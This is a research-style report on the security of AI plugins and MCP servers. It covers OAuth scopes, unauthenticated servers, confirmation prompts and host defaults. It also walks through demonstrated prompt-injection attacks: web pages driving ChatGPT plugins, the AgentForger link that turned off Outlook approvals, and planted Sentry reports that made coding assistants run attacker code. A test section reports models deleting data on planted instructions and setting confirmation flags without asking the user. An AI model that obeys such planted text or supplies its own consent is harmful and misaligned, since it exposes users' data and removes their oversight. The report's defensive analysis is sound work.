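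Anthropic reviews a plugin before listing it in its directory, but that review covers the actions that exist at the time. According to Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, developers can add, change or remove actions by deploying the change to their own server, without resubmitting the plugin. Anthropic has no scheduled re-review, and Claude receives the updated list of actions the next time it connects.

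This lets developers fix a broken or unsafe action within minutes and spares reviewers from approving every corrected description, which would soon create a large backlog. But unless an administrator has restricted new actions, the model can receive one that no user and no reviewer at Anthropic has looked at.

Scopes provide a partial check. Anthropic says tokens carry only the permissions the user granted during sign-in. If Dropbox adds an action that deletes files and the user's token allows only reading, Dropbox should refuse the call until the user grants permission to delete. The check is weaker if the original scopes were broad.

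Claude decides which scopes to request in the following order:

1. If the plugin server lists scopes when it refuses a request without a token, Claude asks for those.
2. Otherwise Claude asks for the scopes in the server's published description of itself.
3. If the plugin advertises no specific scopes, Claude falls back to those that the authorisation server publishes.

The authorisation server handles a service's sign-ins and issues its tokens, and it may serve many applications besides the plugin. Anthropic acknowledges that the server's scopes "may be broader than the connector strictly needs". Suppose a document service publishes scopes for searching, editing and deleting, and a developer builds a plugin that only searches. If the developer forgets to name the search scope, Claude requests all three. The user sees a longer consent screen and can refuse, but many people will assume that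 the plugin needs all three. If the user accepts, the developer could add a delete action a month later without new consent, as with Zapier's scope.

The plugin's developer can prevent this by naming the scopes, but in Ren's sample of older ChatGPT plugins, about half of those with OAuth had no named scopes. Those ChatGPT plugins used a different sign-in design, so the figure may not apply to Claude, but it shows that developers often leave scopes out.

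Claude also adds the `offline_access` scope whenever the authorisation server lists it. The resulting refresh token is convenient for the user but also keeps an overly broad grant valid for longer.

Plugins also tend to accumulate scopes. Shen and colleagues describe plugin servers that request extra scopes for new features and keep them after the features are removed. A token can then permit operations that none of the plugin's current actions perform, which matters little until someone steals the token or the developer adds another action.

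### What a count of permissions leaves out

Permission counts give a rough upper limit on what could go wrong, but they don't show how often things go wrong. Deleting a shape from a Miro whiteboard and overwriting a company's only copy of a contract may both count as one destructive action. The same action is also far more dangerous on an administrator's account than on a trainee's. The counts also don't show whether the host requires a person's approval before the action runs, which could stop many mistakes and attacks.

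The permission counts also contain no information about attackers. Neither Ren nor PromptArmor reports a case in which someone used one of the counted permissions to cause damage. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for one sign of hostile intent, instructions to the model hidden in action descriptions, and found none. The scanner could detect only fairly obvious wording, so it would have missed disguised instructions. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a hostile takeover would look the same from outside, and the registry offers no way to tell them apart.

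Automated counts of permissions can be badly wrong. Kraishan's scanner flagged 127 servers for giving themselves excessively broad authority. When Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand, only 10 were real, which lowered the estimate from 0.88% of servers to 0.21%. The estimate for servers open to the network without proper authentication fell by a much smaller proportion, from 9.6% to 6.8%. Surveys that report a scanner's raw output could easily be off by a factor of four for one problem and nearly right for another.

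### Servers that do not check the caller

Even a narrow permission is risky if the plugin server doesn't check who is using it. A server that requires no token will accept requests from any program that can reach it, and may carry them out with its own credentials for the connected service.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidate MCP servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server should. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) required no authentication before offering their actions, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed token or key.

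When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, put online by mistake, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. A server for public weather data doesn't need a login, so the 40.55% is best read as the share of servers that are safe only if they expose nothing sensitive.

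Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found that 380 of 414 live servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but some of those used other credentials, such as API keys. Padilla also tested only servers that completed the opening exchange, which excluded those that responded with an authentication error. These must have included many servers with a working sign-in. The nearest equivalent to Zhou and colleagues' figure is from a single scan in July 2026, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let a caller run actions with no credential.

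Padilla counted 687 actions on these servers that could run operating-system commands without access controls, and the audit led to 68 vulnerability reports. In one scan, 41.6% of the servers had gone three days later. Many were probably experiments, so any single percentage is a poor guide to the plugins that businesses rely on.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some could let an attacker take over a user's account. But the 119 are under 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the selection favoured weak ones because it included only servers that let new hosts register automatically and left out 316 whose strict company access controls blocked the researchers.

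A related problem, which *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls caller identity confusion, arises when a server checks only the first caller. The user signs in once, and the server stores the credential. When another program that can reach the server requests an action, the server runs it with the user's permission because it doesn't distinguish between callers. The attacker doesn't need to steal a token or trick a model, because the server itself is the confused deputy.

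Huang and colleagues built a program to look for missing or inadequate authorisation checks in the code of 6,137 MCP servers. It traces the code from the point where a request becomes a running action to any sensitive operation, and looks for a check that applies to that call. Where the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, they ran the action to see whether the server would refuse. They judged 2,846 servers (46.4%) insecure because authorisation was missing, stored or reused across calls.

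This is a count of servers with flawed designs, and far fewer may be open to attack. An attack also requires that a user has already authorised the server and that the attacker can reach it. Many MCP servers run on one person's computer and accept no outside connections. The total also includes servers that never check authorisation, some of which may not have access to any user's account.

The researchers separately examined 87 popular open-source MCP-related projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The developers of two of the eight replied that others had already reported similar flaws, and a third project had fixed the problem in its latest release.

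## Who is asked before a destructive action runs

Token and scope checks don't stop a planted instruction, but a person still could if a program shows them a confirmation prompt before the action runs. The host can show the prompt before it forwards the model's call, or the plugin server can hold the call and send a question back through the host. MCP allows both approaches but doesn't enforce either, and host and server developers often expect each other to handle confirmation.

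### The host's prompt and the server's question

With a host prompt, the model proposes a call, the host shows it to the user, and the server receives it only after the user agrees. The server gets no sign that a prompt took place, so it cannot distinguish a call the user approved from one that nobody saw.

The server's method is called elicitation, a request for input that a plugin server sends to the user by way of the host. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), it works as follows:

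1. With each request, the host declares whether it supports elicitation, and whether it can show a form, open a link to a web page, or both.
2. When the server receives a call that it wants to confirm, it returns a question instead of a result.
3. The host shows the user the question and makes clear which server sent it.
4. The user accepts, declines or dismisses the question.
5. The host sends the call again with the answer attached, and the server acts on it.

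If the host doesn't declare support, the server isn't allowed to send the question. It must either run the action anyway (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). The standard doesn't specify which, though it does require servers to handle a user who declines and a host that fails to process the question.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a database server in the official MCP registry that can drop a whole database. The server is written to ask the user first through elicitation, but it fails open, so it drops the database anyway if the client doesn't relay the question. By default, the coding assistant Cline and the chat application LibreChat don't relay such questions or prompt before MCP calls, so a user who connects the server to either one is not asked before the action runs.

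Both hosts comply with MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but in technical standards "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The standard also doesn't specify how to involve the user. This freedom may suit people who build autonomous agents. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) on the labels described below, they see confirmations as friction and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can do less harm.

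### Labels on actions

A host that doesn't prompt the user before every action needs a way to tell a search from a deletion. MCP provides annotations, which are optional labels that a server's developer can attach to each action. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about what the action does.

| Annotation | What "yes" means | Assumed if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The action changes nothing | No |
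| `destructiveHint` | The action may destroy or overwrite things, and doesn't only add to them | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same values is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The action deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes |

A host that follows the defaults treats an unlabeled action as destructive. `destructiveHint` applies only to actions that aren't read-only.

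The meaning of the "destructive" label also varies between vendors. In MCP, the opposite of "destructive" is "additive", so a developer could honestly label sending an email or making a payment as non-destructive, because it adds a message or a transaction and deletes nothing. OpenAI tells developers to use the label for any outcome that is hard or impossible to reverse, which would cover both. A host that prompts only for actions labelled destructive could therefore let a payment through even if the developer labelled it honestly.

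Some developers might lie in their annotations. When annotations were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a label that it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require hosts to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. According to Model Context Protocol, most hosts treat the user's decision to install a server as the sign of trust and make no further distinction.

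If a server labels a deletion as read-only, the deletion may run without a prompt. This is more harmful than the unnecessary prompt a user sees when a server labels a harmless action as destructive. A cautious host could therefore let any server's label add a prompt, but let only a trusted server's label remove one.

Many actions have no annotations. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, a study of what happens when an agent's work breaks off halfway, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) fetched the action lists of 4,838 remote servers in the official registry. Of the 98,291 actions on those lists, 26.0% had no annotations. A single publisher lowered that share by supplying 45% of the actions and setting all four annotation hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share was 47.2%.

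*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* covers servers that run on the user's own computer, which Trofimov and Novikov left out. Among 2,766 actions from 195 randomly drawn servers, 58.8% had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Developers in the random sample annotated either all of a server's actions (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers), and one server offered no actions. Whether a host gets a warning about a deletion therefore depends mostly on who wrote the server.

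Only 3.1% of the actions in Trofimov and Novikov's census were declared destructive. The real share is probably much higher. Yao and colleagues had every action in 40 code repositories listed, and 319 of 1,519 (21%) were destructive, although they used a wider definition than MCP's and a different set of servers. OpenAI requires developers to label actions that write or destroy in ChatGPT's directory, and PromptArmor found the destructive label on about 12% of the actions there.

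### ChatGPT and Copilot

ChatGPT users can choose how often it asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, though not every account has all of them:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything from the app or changes anything in it.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions itself. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
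- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts. The standard account-wide menu leaves it out, but it may be available for a single app or account.

The low-risk setting applies unless another policy overrides it, and it protects a user only as well as ChatGPT judges risk. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include sending a message, editing or deleting a record, changing who can see a file, and buying something. These actions cover most of what an attacker would want to do.

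The approval card sometimes has an "Always allow" button. A user who clicks it to get through one task also approves supported future actions on that account, including any that a planted email later triggers. OpenAI doesn't offer the button to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

The older GPT actions leave more to the developer. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a developer can mark an operation as "consequential", and ChatGPT must then ask the user every time and show no "always allow" button. If the operation is marked as not consequential, the button appears. If the developer does neither, ChatGPT treats ordinary web reads as not consequential and everything else as consequential. This default may explain the complaint on Zapier's forum about ChatGPT's repeated confirmations.

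Microsoft uses the same flag for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot and advises developers to set it on any action with side effects in the other system. As with annotations, the weakness is that the plugin's developer decides whether users may turn off the prompts that protect them from the plugin. A developer who finds prompts annoying can mark a payment as inconsequential.

### How plugin servers confirm

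Yao and colleagues' study, from November 2026, is the only one that measures servers and hosts together. They started with the 17,554 repositories in the official registry that were public, original and written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. They took the 200 with the most GitHub stars and drew another 800 at random. They counted sending messages and moving money as destructive actions, as well as deleting data.

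A rule-based program found 16,711 actions in the 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, mainly from their annotations, descriptions and verbs such as "delete" or "send". The researchers selected 366 of these for close reading. Two language models from different companies classified each action separately, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. The models classified 269 as destructive.

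The researchers sorted destructive actions into five tiers by how the server confirms them. The shares below are estimates for all destructive actions in the registry's eligible repositories.

| Tier | What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Nothing, and the action has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the action has a destructive label | 20% |
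| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the action | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive actions therefore have no confirmation in the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the first two tiers is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for T0 alone.

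The 90% estimate depends on a large correction. In the 40 repositories where the models listed every action, the program had flagged only 54 of the 319 destructive ones. Nearly all the ones it missed were in the two lowest tiers, so adding them raised the estimate. Among flagged actions alone, 28% were in T2, so at most 72% had no confirmation. The correction seems fairly robust, since leaving out any one repository gives a figure between 87% and 91%, but it rests on a small sample.

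Language models did most of the labelling. Two people checked 60 of the actions without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the tier for 58. The researchers also gave the models 54 test cases with known answers, some of them subtly altered, and the models put all 54 in the right tier. The models were less reliable on what counts as destructive. The human checkers disagreed with them on five of the 56 actions the checkers felt sure about, and in all five the models had labelled a reversible or harmless action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the actions labelled destructive.

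Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. In 19 of them, the server requests the user's confirmation by default before destructive actions, covering 168 actions in total. If the host can't relay the request, the servers block 38 of those actions, run 30 anyway, and fall back to a confirmation that the model can supply for the other 100. This means 130 of the 168 actions can run without the user's approval.

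Some developers have deliberately left confirmation to the client. The developer of a plugin for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's own confirmation by default, reasoning that "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts and found that most do not ask first. Of these hosts, 25 are finished applications and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens in each host's code when the model calls an ordinary MCP action in a fresh installation.

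| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs | All hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts the user | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Decides from annotations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A language model decides | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The seven that prompt include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, all tools for programmers. The 16 applications without an approval step include Cline, Goose, LibreChat, Open WebUI and the workflow platforms n8n and Dify. Only six of all 32 hosts without an approval step show elicitation questions to the user by default. On the other 26, a server that fails open will run an ordinary destructive action without asking anyone.

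Including the 16 SDKs makes the total look worse than it is for ordinary users, because SDK makers leave approval to whoever builds an application with the SDK. Seven of the 16 have a dedicated approval option that a developer can turn on, and five more have a general hook for running a check before each call. The figure for applications alone, 16 of 25, is a better guide to what someone finds after installing one.

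OpenAI's Codex CLI is the only host that uses annotations to decide whether to prompt the user. It skips the prompt if an action is labelled read-only and non-destructive, or if it is labelled non-destructive and does not interact with outside systems. An email action accurately labelled "additive" would still trigger a prompt because it reaches other people. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI but replaced the prompt with a language model that judges each call. On the other 39 hosts, a destructive label made no difference, because some would have prompted anyway and the rest ignore the label.

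Hosts also differ in what they do when no one is there to answer, as in a scheduled job. Codex CLI refused to delete anything in that situation, while Crush, a coding assistant that normally prompts the user, approves calls automatically.

A second AI agent, from another vendor, traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. Yao and colleagues also ran seven hosts against a harmless test server. The outcomes matched the reading of the code, except that the released version of the coding agent opencode lacked the elicitation support that the source code contained.

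A much larger survey had similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 applications from GitHub that connect to MCP servers and used a language model to classify their code. They found that 37.2% had a blocking approval step, which holds the call until the user answers. In the other 62.8%, the application's model can run any enabled action without waiting for the user's approval.

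Majeed and colleagues also looked for weaker controls and found that 77.2% of the applications let users switch servers or actions on and off in advance, much as Zapier lets users choose which actions to expose. Logs were more common, at 90.8%, but they help only after an action has run. One in five applications had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted actions.

When the researchers checked 30 applications by hand, the model's labels were right 96.5% of the time. The 37.2% is close to the 32% (eight in 25 applications) where Yao and colleagues found a prompt or an annotation rule active by default, but the two figures measure different things. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, and some of those steps may be off until the user turns them on. Nearly a third of their applications were also developer tools or infrastructure rather than assistants for end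 users.

### Confirmations that the model supplies itself

The T2 actions look safer than they are. Typically the server rejects a deletion unless the call sets a field such as `confirm` to "true", and it returns a message explaining this. The developer presumably hopes that the model will ask the user first, but the model fills in the field itself, and the call doesn't show whether it asked anyone. If planted text has led the model to attempt a deletion, the same model then confirms it. Some servers return a preview with a one-time code to send back, which has the same flaw if the model can send the code itself.

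Yao and colleagues tested this with a server that held a list of notes in memory. The user asked an agent to list the notes and delete a particular one. The list came back with a planted instruction to delete a second note as well. The researchers wrote the instruction in four styles, including a note that seemed to come from the owner and a fake error message. They tried five low-cost models through four SDKs, with five runs for each combination of style and SDK.

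They also varied the server. In one condition, the delete action had only a destructive label. In the other two, it required the confirmation flag, which the planted text mentioned in only one of them. Each number below is the count of unwanted deletions in 80 runs, except in the last column, which gives the total for all 240.

| Model | Label only | Flag, not mentioned in planted text | Flag, mentioned | Total |
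| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 combined runs, while DeepSeek's model never tried to delete it. The choice of SDK made little difference, with 105 to 126 deletions in each SDK's 240 runs of those four models. With only the label in place, all 180 attempted deletions went through, so the user's data was safe only if the model did not follow the text.

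The flag stopped some deletions when the planted text didn't mention it, but 127 of 169 attempts (75%) still succeeded. When the text mentioned the flag, 172 of 175 attempts (98%) succeeded. An attacker can learn about the flag without special access because it is part of the action's published description.

DeepSeek's model also shows why a flag is not evidence of consent. It resisted all the planted text, but when it deleted a note at the user's request, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it and without checking with the user. This did no harm because the user wanted the note deleted, but the model would also have set the flag if it had misread which note the user meant.

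The test used cheap models and one simple task, so we should not expect the same rate of one half from the strongest assistants. But nothing outside the model blocked an attempted deletion, and that would be true whichever model was used.

### Hosts and servers together

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive actions with each host and worked out whether the user would be asked to approve it under default settings. For the 25 applications, the action runs without enforced human approval in 60.7% of pairs. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, and the server does so in about 3%, through elicitation or a separate channel such as an approval web page. Most of the remaining pairs involve Qwen Code, whose language model might or might not block the call. With the SDKs included, the share without enforced approval rises to 74.9%.

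The host determines nearly everything, so these figures depend heavily on which hosts are in the sample. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor but not ChatGPT, the share for applications fell to 47.5%. That is almost exactly what it would be if all seven prompted for practically every destructive action. The researchers relied on the vendors' documentation for these seven because they couldn't read the code.

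The percentages count pairs without weighting them by use, so VS Code counts as much as a chat application with a tiny fraction of its users, and an action that nobody calls counts as much as a popular one of the same kind. The percentages also reflect default settings, which companies and users can change. A company may have turned on approval in a host that ships without it, which would make the real share lower, and a user may have clicked "always allow" in a host that prompts, which would make it higher. Nobody has measured either effect. The study also doesn't measure whether people read the prompts that appear.

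### Changing the defaults

Yao and colleagues recalculated the pairs under three rules. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. The last column shows how often the user would have to answer a prompt about a flagged action that turned out not to be destructive.

| Rule | Destructive, runs without approval | Destructive, server refuses | Not destructive, user is asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
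| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the action is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every server fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Universal client support for elicitation would achieve little unless many more developers wrote questions for the user into their servers, because so few have done so.

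The second change brings by far the most benefit for the burden it adds. The host follows MCP's cautious defaults and prompts for every action except those labelled read-only or non-destructive. The 5.4% that still runs without approval consists of destructive actions labelled as safe. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, and others may be accurate under MCP's narrower definition of "destructive". The 5.4% covers only the actions that the program flagged, and including the ones it missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

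Users would also see more prompts. For harmless actions that look dangerous, the user would have to answer a prompt in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. Plain searches without labels would also trigger prompts, and about half of all actions have no labels. Server developers could remove many of these prompts by labelling their read-only actions, which takes one line of code each. But a dishonest developer could also use labels to remove prompts, and Yao and colleagues assume throughout that the server is honest. A host could skip the prompt only for actions labelled read-only, which would catch deletions wrongly labelled as non-destructive but add still more prompts.

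If every server failed closed, no destructive action would run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal because most hosts don't relay elicitation. Few people would keep using plugins that worked so rarely. Across all 41 hosts, in 14.4% of pairs the server would needlessly refuse an action the user had already approved in the host's prompt, because the server can't detect that approval.

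Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts tell servers that they obtain human approval themselves, just as they already declare support for elicitation. Servers could then refuse a destructive action only when nobody had been asked to approve it. They would have to trust the host's declaration, but they already rely on the host to pass on the user's answer to an elicitation.

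## Attacks demonstrated on real products and incidents in use

Security researchers have made plugins on real products read mail, change settings and send messages for an attacker. These demonstrations prove that an attack could work, but not that criminals have used it. Incidents that affected people outside a test are fewer, and most happened in other ways. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed public case of an attacker using a plugin's execute permission to destroy data on a large scale.

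### Web pages that took control of ChatGPT's plugins

In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that a web page could make ChatGPT use a plugin. ChatGPT opened a page through a browsing plugin, and text on the page led it to search for flights with the Expedia plugin without further input from the user. A flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a more powerful plugin and found Zapier's.

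*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack using the Zapier plugin, which the user had authorised through OAuth and which could read their mail. When ChatGPT opened a page where Rehberger had planted instructions, it followed them, fetched the latest email through Zapier and sent a summary to a server outside the user's control. Rehberger called this "cross plugin request forgery", after an older web attack in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. He believed it was the first time anyone had used planted text to obtain private data through a plugin.

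The attack stole data but changed nothing in the mailbox. If the user had also exposed an action that sends or deletes mail, the page could probably have triggered that too.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be signed in. According to Embrace The Red, the sign-in is essential because an attacker can use planted text to instruct ChatGPT to open any link in the conversation, including a confirmation link. ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation on its own, but an attacker could plant instructions not to. Rehberger also wanted a general solution from OpenAI, such as stopping one plugin from invoking another by default, so that users wouldn't depend on every developer to add a step like Zapier's.

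A later post, Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, describes an attack that did change the connected system. The Chat with Code plugin could act in a user's GitHub account. Rehberger built a web page that made ChatGPT use the plugin to switch all of the user's private code repositories to public. A milder version created a new repository and posted a message in each private one. The owner of an exposed repository can make it private again, but can't recall copies that strangers made in the meantime.

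To see how many plugins might carry this kind of risk, Rehberger downloaded the details of all 445 plugins that OpenAI had approved at the time. Fifty-one of them (11%) used OAuth, which he took as a sign that a plugin probably acts on the user's behalf. In Ren's later, incomplete sample, the share was about 19%. Rehberger tried a few of the 51 and found more that a web page could misuse, including for running code on remote machines. He doesn't say how many he tried, so we can't tell what share of the 51 were vulnerable.

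By then OpenAI's published criteria said it would reject plugins that acted without user confirmation. Chat with Code was in the store anyway, and Rehberger concluded that OpenAI wasn't enforcing the rule. He had contacted the company at least four times and received little feedback, and some plugin developers didn't answer his emails. The post does not mention a fix for Chat with Code.

### Account takeovers without planted text

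An attacker could also get into users' accounts before the model did anything. Carmel found several mistakes in how plugins and ChatGPT handled sign-in (*Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*, 2024). Carmel works at Salt Labs, the research team of Salt Security, which sells API protection.

The most serious flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that developers used to build ChatGPT plugins. One of these plugins, AskTheCode, answered questions about a user's code and stored a credential for the user's GitHub account. PluginLab's server issued a sign-in code for an account without checking who had requested it. An attacker who knew a user's email address could therefore connect their own ChatGPT to that user's AskTheCode account and read the user's private repositories, without the user clicking on anything. The same flaw affected dozens of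 other plugins built with PluginLab.

Another plugin, Charts by Kesem AI, didn't check the return address during sign-in. If a user clicked an attacker's link, Kesem AI sent the user's sign-in code to the attacker. Carmel found the same mistake in several other plugins and pointed out that OpenAI's instructions for developers explained the sign-in process without much attention to security.

ChatGPT's own flaw was in how it installed plugins. OAuth includes a value called `state`, which lets an application check that the user started the sign-in. The value has to be random, but an attacker could guess ChatGPT's. If a user clicked a link prepared by the attacker, ChatGPT would install a plugin of the attacker's choice, connected to the attacker's account, without the user's approval. The plugin's description could then lead ChatGPT to forward the user's messages to the plugin. The attack changed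 the user's settings, but Carmel was mainly concerned with the theft of private conversations.

Carmel's demonstration used AskTheCode to read a private file. An attacker could also have altered or deleted code if AskTheCode's GitHub permission allowed it, but Carmel doesn't specify which permission it held.

Salt Labs reported the installation flaw to OpenAI in July 2023 and the other flaws to PluginLab and Kesem AI in September. All three companies had fixed the problems before publication in March 2024. PluginLab said its investigation found no compromised user data, and Salt Security (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. GPTs were replacing plugins by then, and Carmel considered them a major improvement, partly because ChatGPT warned users before sending data to another company.

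### One link that built a hostile agent

ChatGPT's workspace agents can use an employee's mail, chat and file services and run on a schedule. The employee describes the agent in ordinary language, and an AI builder sets it up. In July 2026 Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, described a flaw it named AgentForger, in which a single link could make the builder create an agent for an attacker.

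The link led to the genuine ChatGPT site and carried the attacker's instructions. The builder submitted them as soon as the page opened, when it should have waited for the user to read and submit them. It then worked under that user's login. The attack worked only if the victim was signed in, had access to workspace agents and had already connected at least one service to ChatGPT.

In the researchers' test, the builder attached services the user had connected earlier, including Outlook, so no new consent screen appeared. It switched Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask", then published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. Finally, it opened a preview, which ran the agent on the user's live accounts even though the name suggests a dry run.

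The change to the approval setting is the most troubling part. Workspace agents asked for approval before write actions by default, which made them more cautious than most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined. The default gave no protection here because the same instructions that called for the action could also turn off approval.

Each time it ran, the finished agent checked its email for messages from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results. Many of the tasks Zenity Labs gave it were to steal information. It mapped the organisation's people and projects, found passwords in Slack and located a staff list with pay data.

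In other tasks, the agent made changes under the victim's name. It posted a Teams message asking colleagues to confirm their login on a fake Microsoft page. The researchers also tested a calendar invitation that included an outsider, and a fraudulent message asking a colleague to approve a $242,500 wire transfer. Colleagues would have had little reason to doubt these messages because they came from a real employee's account.

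Rehberger's web page could use a plugin only while the user had it open. After one click, AgentForger let the attacker keep sending new tasks without the user doing anything more. This attack is the clearest demonstration so far of malicious automation as a recurring workflow.

Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). This closes that route of attack, but it wouldn't by itself fix what Zenity Labs describes as the other root cause, which is that instructions in ordinary language can switch off approvals. Zenity knew of no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

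### Planted text that ran code or changed other agents

Sentry collects error reports from developers' software, and its MCP server lets coding assistants read them. In June 2026, the AI agent security company Tenet Security showed that outsiders could plant instructions in these reports. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's public key, which developers routinely put in the code of their web pages (Muncaster, 2026, *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). When a developer asked the assistant to fix outstanding errors, it read the false report, treated the text as Sentry's own advice and ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

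The Sentry plugin only had to supply text, because the assistant already had a separate permission to run commands on the developer's computer.

Tenet confirmed that the attack worked against more than 100 real targets and reported a success rate of 85% across popular assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The assistants ran the code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. Muncaster doesn't give the number of attempts or the results for each assistant, so the 85% is hard to compare with rates from controlled tests. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys, but the attack can only work on those whose developers have connected a coding assistant to Sentry. Muncaster reports no response or fix from Sentry.

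In an October 2026 demonstration, Zenity's researchers hijacked a public agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform on which companies run their own agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a short summary of press coverage, attributes much of the danger to the platform's default permissions, which let the hijacked agent read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region. An attacker could also have altered the other agents' long-term memory so that they would keep following the attacker's instructions in later sessions.

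### The stolen Salesloft Drift tokens

The incident that affected the most organisations involved stolen OAuth tokens rather than planted text. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and many had used OAuth to connect it to their customer records in Salesforce. Intruders got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott.

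Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the attack for Google and reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys that might open other systems. They also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

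Salesforce had no vulnerability and answered requests that carried valid tokens. An approval step in Drift would not have stopped the attackers, because they went directly to Salesforce. The tokens still worked more than a month after the intrusion into Salesloft's platform, which shows how useful long-lived grants are to attackers.

The attackers altered very little. They deleted the query jobs they had run, apparently to hide their activity, but Salesforce's logs remained. Larsen and colleagues report no changes to the customer records and think the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials.

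Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Customers learned of the theft from Google six days later. On 28 August Google widened its warning and advised companies to treat every token they had stored in Drift as compromised.

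### Tampered releases of two coding assistants

In July 2025 an attacker tried to turn the Amazon Q Developer extension, a coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor, into a tool for deleting its users' data. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to a GitHub token with an overly broad scope in the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

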